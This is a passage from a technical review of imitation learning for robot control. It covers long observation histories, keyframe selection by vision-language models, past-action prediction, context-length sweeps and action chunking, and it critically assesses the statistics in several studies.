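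Randomness in the environment can make the hidden state harder to infer. In three simulated walking tasks, Song and colleagues found that copying a better-informed expert became less competitive with reinforcement learning as they added noise to the motors.

Self-delusion disappears if there is no hidden fact, and it becomes negligible if observations quickly reveal the fact. Ortega and colleagues expect this to be true in many practical domains. A robot with clear camera views may therefore suffer little from self-delusion. The direct tests so far have used bandits and simulated control tasks, not real robots.

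Another option is to hide the fact from the expert too. Their actions then contain no private information about it, and they have to demonstrate how to discover it. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, did this with a real robot arm that inserted pegs into holes. They masked the shape of the hole in the demonstrator's camera view but not in the recordings, and trained a recurrent policy on two shapes. On two new shapes, the policy succeeded 100 and 96 percent of the time, compared with 20 and 17 percent when trained on ordinary demonstrations. The policy could observe the hole throughout, so the experiment tests generalization to new shapes, not self-delusion, but it does show that a policy can learn to explore from people who have to explore themselves. Hiding too much reduces the benefit. When heavy image noise replaced the mask, the demonstrators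 succeeded only 58 percent of the time, and the policy's success on the new shapes fell to 21 and 54 percent.

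## Lemons, passwords and drawers: the case that training histories are too few

A policy that takes a long history as input can fail even when the robot's cameras show everything the expert knew. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage, meaning the demonstrations contain too few of the histories that the policy's own runs produce. In *BPP* (Big Picture Policies), they test this explanation on simulated tasks and propose giving the policy a few selected past frames instead of frames sampled at regular intervals.

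Histories are harder to cover than single images because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. Suppose a robot searches six drawers, and its grip on each handle either holds at the first pull or slips once. If it searches them in a fixed order, there are $2^6 = 64$ possible histories. With twelve drawers there are 4,096, although a slip looks much the same each time. A few hundred demonstrations can include plenty of slips and still miss most combinations of them. Demonstrators also try to avoid mistakes, so runs with several mistakes are especially rare in the data.

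A policy could succeed despite these numbers, because a network that learned to ignore slips would not need to see every combination. Sobol Mark and colleagues therefore measured what their policies had learned about the past.

### Reading the count

In the lemon task, a simulated robot must put two lemons in a bowl and then press a button. A lemon becomes invisible when it touches the bowl, and each run starts with six to ten lemons scattered on the table, so the robot can't tell from the bowl or the table how many it has moved. In another task, the robot must enter the password 1112134 on a grid of nine buttons, whose positions change from run to run. Remembering only the last digit isn't enough, because a 1 can be followed by another 1, a 2 or a 3. A third task has three buttons and gives the robot a new four-digit password in each run. The password always repeats at least one digit.

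They trained diffusion policies on 600 to 900 demonstrations per task. Some policies received only the current observation. Others also received four or five earlier frames, spaced at regular intervals and reaching back 13 seconds in the lemon task and 4 seconds in the password tasks. An "oracle" policy received the current observation and the true progress count. Policies with plain history avoided the near-total failure that earlier work had reported but performed well below the oracle.

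To find out why, Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the fixed-password task to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed so far from the policy's internal features. Training the classifier did not change the policy. On new expert runs, the classifier predicted the count accurately whether the policy output chunks of 10 actions or 50. On the policies' own runs, its error was 7.2 times as high as on expert runs with chunks of 10, which was close to guessing, and 2.9 times as high with chunks of 50.

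Shorter chunks also made the history-conditioned policy perform much worse, while the oracle hardly changed. A policy that learned to predict 50 actions but executed only 10 at a time still did significantly better than one that learned to predict 10. So at least part of the benefit of longer chunks came from what the network learned in training, not from acting open loop. One plausible reason is that the next 10 actions mostly continue the current motion, which the network can predict from the arm's recent positions, while the next 50 are more likely to include choosing another button.

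Their next experiment trained the image encoder on the true count, as a second objective alongside predicting actions. This should have helped if the policy had failed to extract the count from its history. Count accuracy rose on new expert runs, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86 to 18 percent, close to the 14 percent expected from guessing among the seven possible counts. The task score fell from 55.5 to 19.0 percent.

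That score is the share of digits the robot entered correctly, not the share of passwords it completed. A policy that pressed 1 seven times would get four digits right and score 57 percent. The original 55.5 percent is therefore weak evidence that the policy tracked its progress, and the classifier's 86 percent is better evidence.

Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage, not the architecture or the training objective. The experiment shows that fitting the expert's histories more closely can make a policy worse when it acts on its own. But their other results show that objective and architecture matter too. With the same demonstrations, longer chunks helped, and freezing the image encoder after training it on single observations lowered the password score from 55.5 to 43.5 percent. The fall in accuracy to 18 percent may also be partly a result of the poor performance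 rather than its cause, because a policy that presses the wrong buttons produces stranger histories, which are harder to read.

### Predicting past actions

In past-token prediction, a related idea, the policy learns to output the actions the robot has already taken as well as those it should take next. Torne and colleagues developed it after running a test for copying, similar to Wen and colleagues', that compares how well earlier actions predict later ones for the policy and for the expert. Policies trained by plain regression copied more than the expert did. Diffusion policies had the opposite problem, with actions 10 to 100 times less predictable than those in the demonstrations.

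With a context of $k$ past steps and a horizon of $h$ future steps, the policy predicts the whole sequence

$$(\hat a_{t-k},\dots,\hat a_t,\dots,\hat a_{t+h}) = \pi(o_{t-k},\dots,o_t),$$

and the loss covers both the past and the future actions. The input contains only observations, so the network has to work out from them what the robot did. Ideally, this keeps information about the past available when the network chooses the next action.

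Training on long image histories is expensive, so Torne and colleagues split it into stages:

1. They train the image encoder in a policy with a short history.
2. They freeze the encoder, run it once on every training frame and store the resulting features.
3. They train the rest of the policy to predict past and future actions from long sequences of stored features.

Past-token prediction also provides a check while the robot is acting. The policy can generate several candidate sequences, and the robot follows the one whose past actions best match those it actually carried out. Using five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5 percent on three difficult simulated tasks.

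In one simulated memory task, a robot arm had to move a block to the center and then return it to its starting place. A diffusion policy with a long history succeeded 98 percent of the time with past-token prediction and 20 percent without it. With almost no history, the success rate was 28 percent. A regression policy with the long history reached 100 percent without past-token prediction, so the method seems to have fixed a weakness of this diffusion policy rather than a general weakness of long histories. On four real tasks, policies using past-token prediction averaged 70 percent, against 15 percent for policies with almost no history. Agarwal and colleagues later found it unclear whether past-token prediction helps on its own and credited some of the gain to the frozen encoder.

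Sobol Mark and colleagues argue that past-token prediction helps when past actions reveal the state of the task. If a robot is swapping two mugs, its past movements show which mug it has already placed. But a robot searching drawers makes the same movement when it pulls away from an empty drawer as when its grip has slipped. Lifting the gripper from a pile of marshmallows also involves the same actions whether or not it holds any. In the lemon task, past actions contain the count, but they also contain the positions of the lemons the demonstrator happened to choose, and the policy can overfit to these.

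This explanation matches the pattern in their results, though they devised it after seeing those results. Their version of Torne and colleagues' method also trained the encoder on all the history frames instead of freezing it, so they did not test the full method.

### Selecting key moments

BPP changes the policy's input and keeps ordinary behavior cloning. For each task, an engineer defines a key event, such as the opening of a drawer, and writes a yes-or-no question about it. Once a second, a vision-language model (Gemini 3 Pro in their experiments) answers the question from the current wrist-camera images, in most tasks with the previous ones for comparison. Let $\phi(o_t)$ be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The system keeps a frame only when the answer changes from no to yes, which engineers call a rising edge:

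$$\mathcal{K} = \{t : \phi(o_t) = 1 \text{ and } \phi(o_{t-1}) = 0\}.$$

For the drawer search, the question is whether a drawer is open. If the answers are no, yes, yes, yes, no, yes, the system keeps the second and sixth frames, one for each newly opened drawer. The policy receives these keyframes together with the current observation. Ten failed pulls on a handle add nothing to the stored history, because the drawer stays closed.

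The model takes three to five seconds on average to answer, so a policy trained with instant keyframes would rely on information that arrives late in practice. During training, the system therefore hides any keyframe less than $\Delta = 3$ seconds old:

$$\mathcal{K}_t^{\Delta} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} : k \le t - \Delta\}.$$

If the robot opens a drawer at second 10, the training input includes that keyframe only from second 13. This is called latency masking. On the real robot, the policy receives each keyframe as soon as the answer arrives.

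In the lemon and fixed-password tasks, the keyframe policy's features gave the correct count about as reliably on its own runs as on expert runs. With plain history or past-token prediction, accuracy dropped sharply on the policy's own runs. The keyframe policy also outscored every policy except the oracle in all three simulated tasks, and it beat the oracle on the variable password. It trained faster too, taking 12.8 hours for the drawer search compared with 21.7 hours for plain history.

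Other systems use keyframes differently. *Scaling up Memory for Robotic Control via Experience Retrieval*, the conference version of *MemER*, gives them to a high-level model that writes text instructions for a low-level policy. In BPP, the policy that moves the arms receives the images directly, so it can use details that a short instruction would omit. *EventVLA* (2026) needs no outside detector because its policy predicts which upcoming frames to store.

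### Results on a real robot

Sobol Mark and colleagues tested four tasks on a two-armed robot, training on 200 or 250 demonstrations per task. The marshmallow task required two handfuls and then a button press. In another task, the robot had to replace the mug in a coffee machine with a different one. In the drawer search, it had to find keys hidden in one of six drawers, split between two cabinets. The demonstrator privately chose which cabinet to start with and whether to search from the top or the bottom. In the stacking puzzle, the robot had to take apart a stack of three colored pieces, put each on a matching circle, and rebuild the stack in its original order.

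| Policy input or method | Drawer search | Marshmallows | Mug replacement | Stacking puzzle (partial score) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 11.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 14.4% |
| Plain history | 0.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 21.0% | 12.8% |
| Past-token prediction | 0.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 31.8% |
| Keyframes (BPP) | 33.3% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 53.6% |

They advertise a success rate 70 percent higher than that of the best alternative. That gain is relative, since the average success rates are 53.6 and 31.8 percent, a difference of 22 percentage points. The averages also mix two measures. For the stacking puzzle, they report the share of pieces placed correctly, because almost no run was a complete success. Keyframes and past-token prediction each completed the puzzle in 2 of 18 runs. If only complete runs count, the averages fall to about 42 and 22 percent, and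 the relative gain is larger.

The samples are small. The drawer search also had 18 runs per policy. The keyframe policy completed six and the policy given only the current frame completed two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The keyframe policy's advantage over plain history is more convincing because it appears in all four tasks.

Even so, some of the plain-history policy's failures may come from missing information rather than unfamiliar histories. The policy received only four or five past frames. In the marshmallow task, these were three seconds apart, so they could miss the moment of a drop. In the drawer search, they went back 25 seconds, although a successful run could take up to 90. Sobol Mark and colleagues chose the windows to contain what an ideal policy would need, but if the robot loses time on failed grasps, a crucial frame can fall outside the window. Keyframes,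 by contrast, stay in the input until the end of the run.

### Wrong keyframes and late ones

Most of BPP's failures came from gaps in the demonstrations. For example, the robot sometimes dropped the keys inside a drawer, which had never happened in training. Keyframes can shorten the stored history, but the current observation can still be unfamiliar.

False detections were rarer. In the marshmallow task, for example, the vision-language model counted some drops when the gripper was empty. The prompt's wording may have contributed. The question is whether the robot has just dropped marshmallows, but under the prompt's instructions the model should answer yes if the gripper is open above the bowl and was closed before. An empty gripper that opens over the bowl meets that condition.

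Delay mattered in the mug task when the upper mug started in the machine, because the robot then had to make its next decision soon after picking up a mug, sometimes before the keyframe arrived. Delays averaged three to five seconds, so many keyframes must also have taken longer to arrive than the three seconds the policy had trained with.

To estimate how much imperfect detection lowers success, Sobol Mark and colleagues gave a mug policy the first frame of each run, which shows which mug is in the machine. It succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent with detected keyframes. They considered the drop modest. But the comparison removes detection errors and delay while also changing which frame the policy receives. The mug task also doesn't require counting. In the marshmallow task, which does, one false keyframe can change the count and end the run.

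*MomentMem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested BPP-style selection on recordings of nine other simulated tasks. It used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and queried it twice a second with the current frame and the one from half a second earlier. The model detected 69.5 percent of the key events but also marked 4.2 percent of the other frames as keyframes. At that rate, a one-minute recording, with about 120 queries, would produce about five false keyframes, more than the number of real events in many memory tasks.

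They give two reasons for the errors. Some events can't be recognized from two frames, such as the moment when a spring reaches its deepest point, because two frames don't show whether it has started to return. The rising-edge rule also turns brief errors into extra keyframes. If a drawer stays open and the model outputs yes, no, yes, the system stores two keyframes for the same open drawer. They also trained a selector on labeled events, partly with its own earlier selections in memory, and it caught 95.8 percent of events and marked only 0.14 percent of other frames. They chose tasks that depend on brief visual details, so BPP's own tasks may be easier for an untrained detector. They did not run the BPP-style selector in closed loop, so the effect of these errors on task success is unknown.

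Correct keyframes don't guarantee good control either. Dashora and colleagues built a keyframe policy inspired by BPP and tuned it for each of four tasks. It averaged 66.8 percent success, compared with 91.5 percent for their own method. Their method uses a vision-language model only in training and compresses the history into a learned representation. Every time the keyframe policy failed in their simulated drawer task, the robot had chosen the right drawer but missed the handle or froze while opening it.

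They also tested a policy with perfectly timed keyframes in both training and deployment, and it still fell short of full success. Randomly shifting the keyframes in training by a moderate amount improved it, while larger shifts made it worse. With exact timing, the policy trained on too narrow a range of inputs, and with very loose timing, the range was too wide for the demonstrations to cover. Keyframes therefore reduce the coverage problem but don't remove it.

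### When more demonstrations are enough

If poor coverage is the problem, more demonstrations should help a policy with plain history. Sobol Mark and colleagues tested this on the mug task, for which five people had recorded 900 demonstrations. At first, adding data made the plain-history policy worse, probably because the demonstrators' behavior became more varied. With enough data, though, it matched the keyframe policy.

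This supports the coverage explanation but weakens the argument from exponential growth. The main comparison used 200 demonstrations, and the plain-history policy needed at most four and a half times as many to catch up. That increase would hardly have been enough if the policy had to see most of the possible histories, so the policy must have learned which differences between histories to ignore.

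The result also fits other explanations based on scarce data. Yue and colleagues' work on video games suggests that more demonstrations can also improve a policy that copies its last action. A sharper test would start from the same training set and compare adding ordinary demonstrations with adding an equal amount of data in which the expert takes over after the policy's own mistakes. If coverage is the bottleneck, the corrections should help much more.

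## An MIT sweep of context lengths: when plain long history works

Agarwal and colleagues at MIT trained close to 200 diffusion policies to find out whether long histories are as harmful as earlier work had reported. They varied the task, the data, the network and the context length, whereas Sobol Mark and colleagues had varied the number of demonstrations on one task, with one network and one context length. With enough demonstrations and a suitable network, long histories did little or no harm on most of the MIT tasks, and they helped on tasks that needed memory.

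### Five tasks and three amounts of data

Three of their simulated tasks need almost no memory. In Lift the robot picks up a cube, in Square it fits a square nut over a peg, and in Push-T it pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The other two need memory. In push-and-return, a block starts on the left or the right, and the robot must push it to the center, move to a neutral position, and then push the block back to its starting side. Grasp-and-return has the same structure, but the robot picks up a brick instead of pushing a block.

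For each task, they estimated how many demonstrations an engineer would usually collect, then trained policies on half, all and double that number.

| Task | Demonstrations (half, usual, double) | Context lengths, in time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 25, 50, 100 | 1 to 20 |
| Square | 50, 100, 200 | 1 to 20 |
| Push-T | 80, 160, 320 | 1 to 20 |
| Push-and-return | 24, 48, 96 | 4 to 80 |
| Grasp-and-return | 12, 24, 48 | 4 to 48 |

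The policies received every frame in the window. They predicted about 16 future actions and all the past actions in the window, because Chi and colleagues' original diffusion policy code does so. So the approach that Agarwal and colleagues call naive scaling includes a form of past-token prediction, which the plain-history policies of Torne and colleagues and of Sobol Mark and colleagues lacked.

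Each success rate comes from 200 simulated runs, so a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That margin does not cover random variation between training runs, because the MIT researchers trained only one policy per setting. They also tested up to 13 saved versions of each policy and reported the best result. If all 13 versions had a true success rate of 50 percent, the best measured rate would average about 56 percent. This inflates the results at every context length, so it is unlikely to explain the broad trends, but small differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

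Picking the best checkpoint, or saved version of a policy, may also favor long contexts. Agarwal and colleagues believe that with few demonstrations, long-context policies benefit from earlier checkpoints, which have overfit less. An engineer who can't test every checkpoint in a simulator might end up with a worse policy.

### Forgiving tasks need less data

On Lift, longer contexts did not lower success at any dataset size. On Square and Push-T, success fell beyond short contexts when the policies were trained on half the usual data. The drop shrank with more demonstrations, and on Square with 200 demonstrations it was no longer statistically significant.

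With only 24 demonstrations of push-and-return, long-context policies did worse than short-context ones, even though the task requires memory. With 48 or 96, success rose with context length as expected. For grasp-and-return, 12 demonstrations were enough for reasonable results at long contexts.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the difference by how much error each movement tolerates. In the grasping demonstrations, a program always placed the gripper at the center of the brick. The long-context policies missed the center by 1.2 to 1.4 centimeters on average and still succeeded, because the gripper can hold the brick off center. But an off-center push can turn the block, so the next push starts from a worse position. In the theory of continuous control, this is the difference between deviations that shrink and deviations that grow. Error tolerance may not explain the whole difference, though,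 because a person steered the robot in the pushing demonstrations, and a program's movements may be easier to learn.

*Short-to-Long Distillation* also finds that the value of history depends on the amount of data. With enough data, a longer action history could replace long action chunks without lowering performance.

On a real robot arm, Agarwal and colleagues tried the marshmallow task with 100 demonstrations and a context of 92 steps. All three networks they compared had high success rates, although 20 trials give only a rough estimate. Sobol Mark and colleagues had reported 25 percent success for plain history on their version of the task, with 250 demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that grasping from a full bowl is easy, since even a badly aimed grasp catches some marshmallows. That can't explain the gap, because the robot in the earlier experiment also grasped from a full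 bowl. The two experiments used different robots and cameras, and the earlier policy received only a few widely spaced frames, so any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

### How the network takes in the history

Agarwal and colleagues compared three designs for a diffusion policy's network:

- **UNet with FiLM.** A UNet is a convolutional network that compresses the action sequence and then expands it again. FiLM joins the features of all past frames into one long vector, which the network uses to scale and shift its internal signals.
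- **UNet with cross-attention.** The features of each time step stay separate, and the UNet uses attention to draw on them.
- **Diffusion transformer.** A transformer replaces the UNet and also draws on the history through cross-attention.

The two UNets performed similarly at short contexts. At long contexts with little data, the cross-attention UNet did better, but its lead shrank with more data. The FiLM network also grew with context length, from about 89 million parameters at 2 steps to 235 million at 80, while the cross-attention network stayed at 151 million. Agarwal and colleagues therefore resized the FiLM networks to match and repeated the comparison with half the usual data. The result did not change, so the difference in size did not cause the advantage.

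The diffusion transformer failed in many of the simulated settings, even though Agarwal and colleagues had given it more layers than in earlier work and more correction steps for each action sequence. Doubling the data did not noticeably help. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Torne and colleagues may have found plain history so harmful because they used this design.

Torne and colleagues' own results give some support to this. They tested both diffusion policies and simpler regression policies, which output a single best guess. The table shows success rates in percent with a short history (two frames) and a long one (16 frames).

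| Task | Diffusion, short history | Diffusion, long history | Diffusion, long history with past-token prediction | Regression, short history | Regression, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 |
| Square | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 |
| Tool Hang | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 |
| Transport | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 |

On Square, the longer history lowered the diffusion policy's success from 79 to 17 percent but raised the regression policy's from 19 to 78 percent. The history therefore contained useful information that the diffusion policy failed to use. Push-T is an exception, since the longer history hurt both kinds of policy.

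The data differed too. Torne and colleagues used Square demonstrations from several people, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used a set recorded by proficient demonstrators. More varied demonstrations may make long histories harder to learn from, as Sobol Mark and colleagues suspected was the case in their mug task.

### Failing to push, or failing to remember

A policy can fail push-and-return because it handles the block badly or because it forgets which side the block came from. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues counted a run as completing the manipulation if the robot moved the block to the center and then to either side. Contextual success is the share of these completed runs that ended on the correct side, so

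$$\text{task success} = \text{manipulation completion} \times \text{contextual success}.$$

Suppose the robot completes the manipulation in 80 of 200 runs and chooses the correct side in 76 of those 80. Manipulation completion is 40 percent (80/200), contextual success is 95 percent (76/80) and task success is 38 percent (76/200). A policy that guesses the side has a contextual success of about 50 percent.

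With 24 demonstrations, the long-context policies often failed to complete the manipulation, while short-context policies completed it reliably with any amount of data. But when a long-context policy did finish, it usually chose the correct side. As the data grew, policies completed the manipulation more often, and task success rose too. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that long-context policies fail mainly because they don't learn to manipulate well, and seldom because they lose track of the past. Similarly, Torne and colleagues observed that policies with plain history tended to fail at grasping and placing.

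The split can't fully separate the two causes, because it tests memory only in runs that the robot finishes. A memory failure may keep the robot from finishing, and the run then counts as a manipulation failure. Agarwal and colleagues saw this in grasp-and-return, where policies with short contexts rarely completed the manipulation, however much data they had. Four steps of history did not show whether the robot was carrying the brick to the center or back again. The robot switched between the two, and the jerky motion led to collisions and failed grasps. In push-and-return the current image is more informative, because the robot has to be on one side of the block to push it left and on the other to push it right.

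These tasks also require very simple memory, since the robot only has to remember one fact with two possible values. The push-and-return data included mirrored copies of demonstrations, so both sides had matching examples. In Sobol Mark and colleagues' password task, a policy has to track seven stages, and its features stopped tracking the count during its own runs. Both findings can be true if a policy can keep one early fact in a long history but has trouble updating a count as its own mistakes enter that history. Agarwal and colleagues left versions with more return locations to future work, so they did not test how data needs grow with the number of things to remember.

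Eighty steps is also no longer an especially long context. *RoboTTT* (2026) describes a policy with a context of 8,000 steps. It uses test-time training, which stores the past by updating some of the network's weights while the robot acts.

### Lower loss and lower success

Agarwal and colleagues compared the loss and success rate of every saved checkpoint in one setting, the Square task with 50 demonstrations and a UNet with FiLM. As the context grew, the training and validation losses fell, but so did the success rate.

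The long-context policies had lower loss on both training and unseen demonstrations, but did worse in closed loop. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where validation loss rises as training loss falls. Agarwal and colleagues take the pattern as a sign of distribution shift. Policies with the copycat problem show the same pattern, but we can't tell from the loss curves whether these policies were copying their past actions.

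Part of the drop in loss may arise simply because the policies also predict the past actions in their window, which are easier to infer than future ones because the history shows how the arm moved. Past and current actions make up 2 of the 16 predicted actions at a context of 2 steps, and 20 of 36 at 20 steps. If the plotted loss averages over the whole sequence, it could fall even if the policy predicts future actions no better. The lower loss would then be weaker evidence that long-context policies fit the expert's next actions better, though the lower success rate would still need explaining. The curves also come from single training runs of the UNet, which coped less well with long histories.

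### Training on many context lengths

Since short-context policies did better with little data, Agarwal and colleagues tried training one policy on both short and long histories. In variable-history training, each training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a context length $m$ at random, between a minimum and the full length.
2. It gives the policy only the last $m$ observations.
3. The policy predicts the future actions and some or all of the past actions in that shorter window, and the algorithm updates the network.

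The lengths follow one of two schedules. "Random sprinkle" uses the full length 80 percent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the shorter lengths. With a minimum of 1 and a full length of 20, each shorter length comes up about 1 percent of the time. "Progressive" starts with only the shortest length, adds longer ones one at a time during the first half of training, and then switches to random sprinkle.

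This keeps the policy from relying on older information for every decision, as Bansal and colleagues' dropout of past motion did in driving. The short histories also let the policy practice the basic movements.

With half the usual data, success was 1.25 to 2 times that of the best policy trained on a single long context, depending on the task. Long-context policies now matched the best short-context ones, so the extra history no longer hurt performance on Square and Push-T. Matching a short-context policy is a weaker result in push-and-return, because such a policy has to guess the side.

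The best settings depended on the data. When plain long history did worse than short history, the progressive schedule worked best, with the policy predicting only a few past actions. When there was enough data for plain long history to work, random sprinkle with the policy predicting all past actions was better. This was the case for grasp-and-return even with 12 demonstrations. An engineer with a new task would not know in advance which case applies, but the progressive version is probably safer, because with the usual amount of data it improved Square and Push-T and did not make push-and-return worse.

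### Does a frozen encoder help?

Torne and colleagues credited their results to past-token prediction and treated freezing the image encoder as a way to save computation. On Push-T, they found that a policy with a frozen encoder did as well as one trained with past-token prediction throughout. Storing the image features also let them reach the same success in 20 percent of the training time. These tests show that freezing the encoder did little harm, but they don't show whether it contributed to the gains.

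Agarwal and colleagues tested past-action prediction and encoder freezing separately, using the UNet with cross-attention. They first trained policies with and without past-action prediction, without freezing the encoder. With the usual amount of data, predicting past actions helped long-context policies on Square and push-and-return. With half the data it made little difference, and at short contexts its effect showed no clear pattern. They then kept past-action prediction and froze the encoder after training it in a short-context policy. Freezing raised success on Square and Push-T, which suggests the two parts work together, but push-and-return did not follow this pattern. Variable-history training did as well or better without freezing anything.

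They also retested Torne and colleagues' method of choosing among several candidate sequences by how well each matches past actions. On Square, 176 of 200 runs succeeded with the method and 175 without it. On Push-T, 190 succeeded with it and 188 without it. These differences are far too small to count as an effect.

Sobol Mark and colleagues found the opposite in the password task, where freezing the encoder lowered their plain-history policy's score. They argue that the encoder must learn to extract different features from past frames than from the current one.

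One difference is that their plain-history policy did not predict past actions. Torne and colleagues' plain-history diffusion policies also had frozen encoders and did not predict past actions, and they reached only 17 percent on Square. Freezing the encoder may therefore help only when the policy also predicts past actions, which would reconcile most of these results.

Whether a frozen encoder is enough may also depend on the task. On Square and Push-T, a short-context policy can succeed, so its encoder has already learned to extract what the task requires. In the password task, the frozen encoder came from a policy that saw only the current image and could not know which button came next. That encoder may not have learned to extract the details that show which buttons the robot has already pressed. A frozen encoder was enough when Torne and colleagues' policies had to return a block to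 its starting place. Those policies had to remember the block's position, which even a memoryless policy must extract from the image to pick the block up.

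## Acting in chunks as a substitute for memory

Most cloned policies act in chunks, carrying out several actions before they observe again. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) describes this as trading quick reactions for consistent behavior. The best robots trained with reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually replan as often as they can. Zeng and colleagues asked why cloned policies do better when they act in chunks, and argue that long chunks mainly make up for missing memory.

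One common explanation for why longer action horizons help is that they give the robot actions to execute while the policy computes its next chunk. That matters on real hardware, but longer horizons also help in simulation, where the simulator can pause during the computation. Another explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation against their own.

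### One task, three experts

Their main task is simulated furniture assembly, in which a robot arm picks up a table leg, inserts it into the table top and screws it in. They collected 200 demonstrations from each of three experts. The first was a Markovian script, which chose each action from the current and previous states. The policies also received two frames, so the script used no older information than the policies did.

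The second expert was the same script with hidden pauses and plans. Before each run, it selected small offsets to its target positions. It also waited up to 16 steps before moving to the next stage and repeated its alignment movements up to three times. The third expert was a person steering the robot.

Every policy predicted 15 future actions, and the robot executed between 1 and 15 of them (the horizon) before the next prediction. At ten actions a second, a horizon of 15 means 1.5 seconds without feedback. For each horizon, Zeng and colleagues ran five saved versions of the policy 500 times each and reported the best result.

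With the Markovian script, success was highest at a horizon of 1 and fell almost steadily as the horizon grew. With the human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate horizon, and it did so again when the hidden pauses and plans were added to the script. The two scripts differ only in those additions, so this is strong evidence that hidden pauses and plans can make longer horizons useful.

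Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between human and Markovian experts: pushing a T-shaped block, fitting a gear onto a shaft, and completing four chores in a kitchen. These comparisons are less controlled, because a person differs from a program in many ways. In the gear task, Zeng and colleagues also added a little noise to the Markovian script's actions, since flawless insertions would have left the policy with too little data about nearby states. The noise guards against compounding error, so the gear result does not show that a horizon of 1 would be best without it.

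### Hovering and switching

At short horizons, policies trained on demonstrations from people or from the modified script often failed by hovering. The robot repeatedly lined up the table leg with the hole but never inserted it. In the kitchen, it headed for the light switch, swerved toward a knob and hit it.

Suppose the expert holds the leg still above the hole for nine frames and inserts it at the tenth. All ten frames look alike, so a policy can't tell from one frame whether to wait or insert. Two frames of context hardly help, because they show that the arm is still but not how long it has been still.

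A policy that reproduced these proportions exactly would move after ten frames on average, and only about 4 percent of its pauses would last more than 30 frames. But a policy that always took the most common action would wait forever, like the car that never restarts at a green light. Zeng and colleagues note that diffusion policies tend to overfit instead of learning the full range of the expert's actions, and that a policy that repeats a cycle once usually repeats it many times. Lazzati and colleagues found that their diffusion policies seldom gave clearly different predictions for the same observation.

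A cycle can also arise when no single demonstration contains one. In one demonstration, the expert might approach the hole from the left and correct to the right, and in another do the reverse. A policy with a short context can follow the first demonstration until it reaches a frame that also appears in the second, then follow the second one back.

Executing a long chunk reduces both problems. If the policy predicts 15 actions just before the ten-frame pause and the robot executes them all, the chunk can contain the whole pause and the insertion. A robot that executes $h$ actions at a time has about a $1/h$ chance of replanning at a given ambiguous frame, and it cannot get trapped in a cycle shorter than $h$ steps.

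At long horizons, the robot mostly failed by missing the hole or by continuing to turn the leg while the table top slid away. These failures were rare at short horizons, where the policy could correct its aim. An intermediate horizon worked best because it balanced the risk of getting stuck against the risk of reacting too late.

### More demonstrations and expert corrections

If long horizons helped mainly by limiting compounding error, they should become less useful once the training data cover more of the states the policy reaches. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the furniture task in two ways, first by training policies on 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 demonstrations from each script.

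With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the Markovian script did best at a horizon of 4. Hidden pauses can't explain this, so compounding error mattered here. From 200 demonstrations upward, adding data favored shorter horizons only slightly.

The second test used human-gated DAgger, in which a person decides when the expert takes over. Each of the three rounds worked as follows:

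1. The policy acts until it has failed 50 times.
2. A person marks the moment in each failed run when the policy began to go wrong.
3. The simulation returns to that moment, and the script completes the task from there.
4. Forty of these corrections join the training data, and the policy trains again.

They did this separately for horizons of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, with both scripts, so one person had to mark 1,500 failed runs. With the Markovian script, the corrections slightly favored short horizons over long ones. With the modified script, they did not noticeably favor either. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and screwing errors but did not fix the hovering.

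The modified script gave this result because its corrections contained the same hidden pauses as its demonstrations, so the policy learned to wait from both. The test does show that better coverage cannot replace missing information. But Zeng and colleagues ran these tests on only one task, and their claim that compounding error is secondary may not hold for tasks that tolerate less error.

### Longer context, shorter horizons

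If missing memory is the problem, giving the policy more history should make short horizons work. Zeng and colleagues trained furniture policies on 200 human demonstrations with contexts of 2 to 20 frames. The best horizon was 6 with 2 frames and became shorter as the context grew, falling to 1 or 2 with 16 or 20 frames.

Their network has two image encoders, one for the whole history and one for the latest two frames. During training, they hid the second encoder's output 30 percent of the time so that the policy could not rely on recent frames alone. A network without the second encoder showed the same trend, though less smoothly.

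They then used the modified script to compare dataset sizes. With 200 demonstrations, long-context policies still did poorly at horizons below 4. With 1,000, the best long-context policy used a horizon below 4 and succeeded 93.2 percent of the time, while the best two-frame policy used a horizon of 6 and succeeded 90.6 percent of the time.

The gap is only 2.6 percentage points, or 13 more successes in 500 runs. Chance could produce a difference of this size, and the long-context figure was chosen as the best from more combinations of context and horizon. So the experiment doesn't establish that long context raises peak success on this task. The evidence is stronger that a policy with enough history and data can do about as well as the best short-context policy while receiving feedback much more often.

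The benefit was larger in two tasks on a real two-armed robot. In one, the robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle into its cap. In the other, it had to slide a slip of paper into a barely larger plastic bag without creasing the paper. The policies trained on 516 and 540 demonstrations, and each figure in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Context | Pill, horizon 2 | Pill, horizon 4 | Pill, horizon 8 | Paper, horizon 2 | Paper, horizon 4 | Paper, horizon 8 |
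|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 frames | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 8 frames | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 frames | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

The best result with 8 frames of context beat the best with 2 by three successes on the pill task and one on the paper task, which is too little to prove an advantage. There is stronger evidence that the effect of context length depends on the horizon. Across both tasks, going from 2 to 8 frames raised successes at horizon 2 from 22 to 35 out of 40, but lowered them at horizon 8 from 31 to 23.

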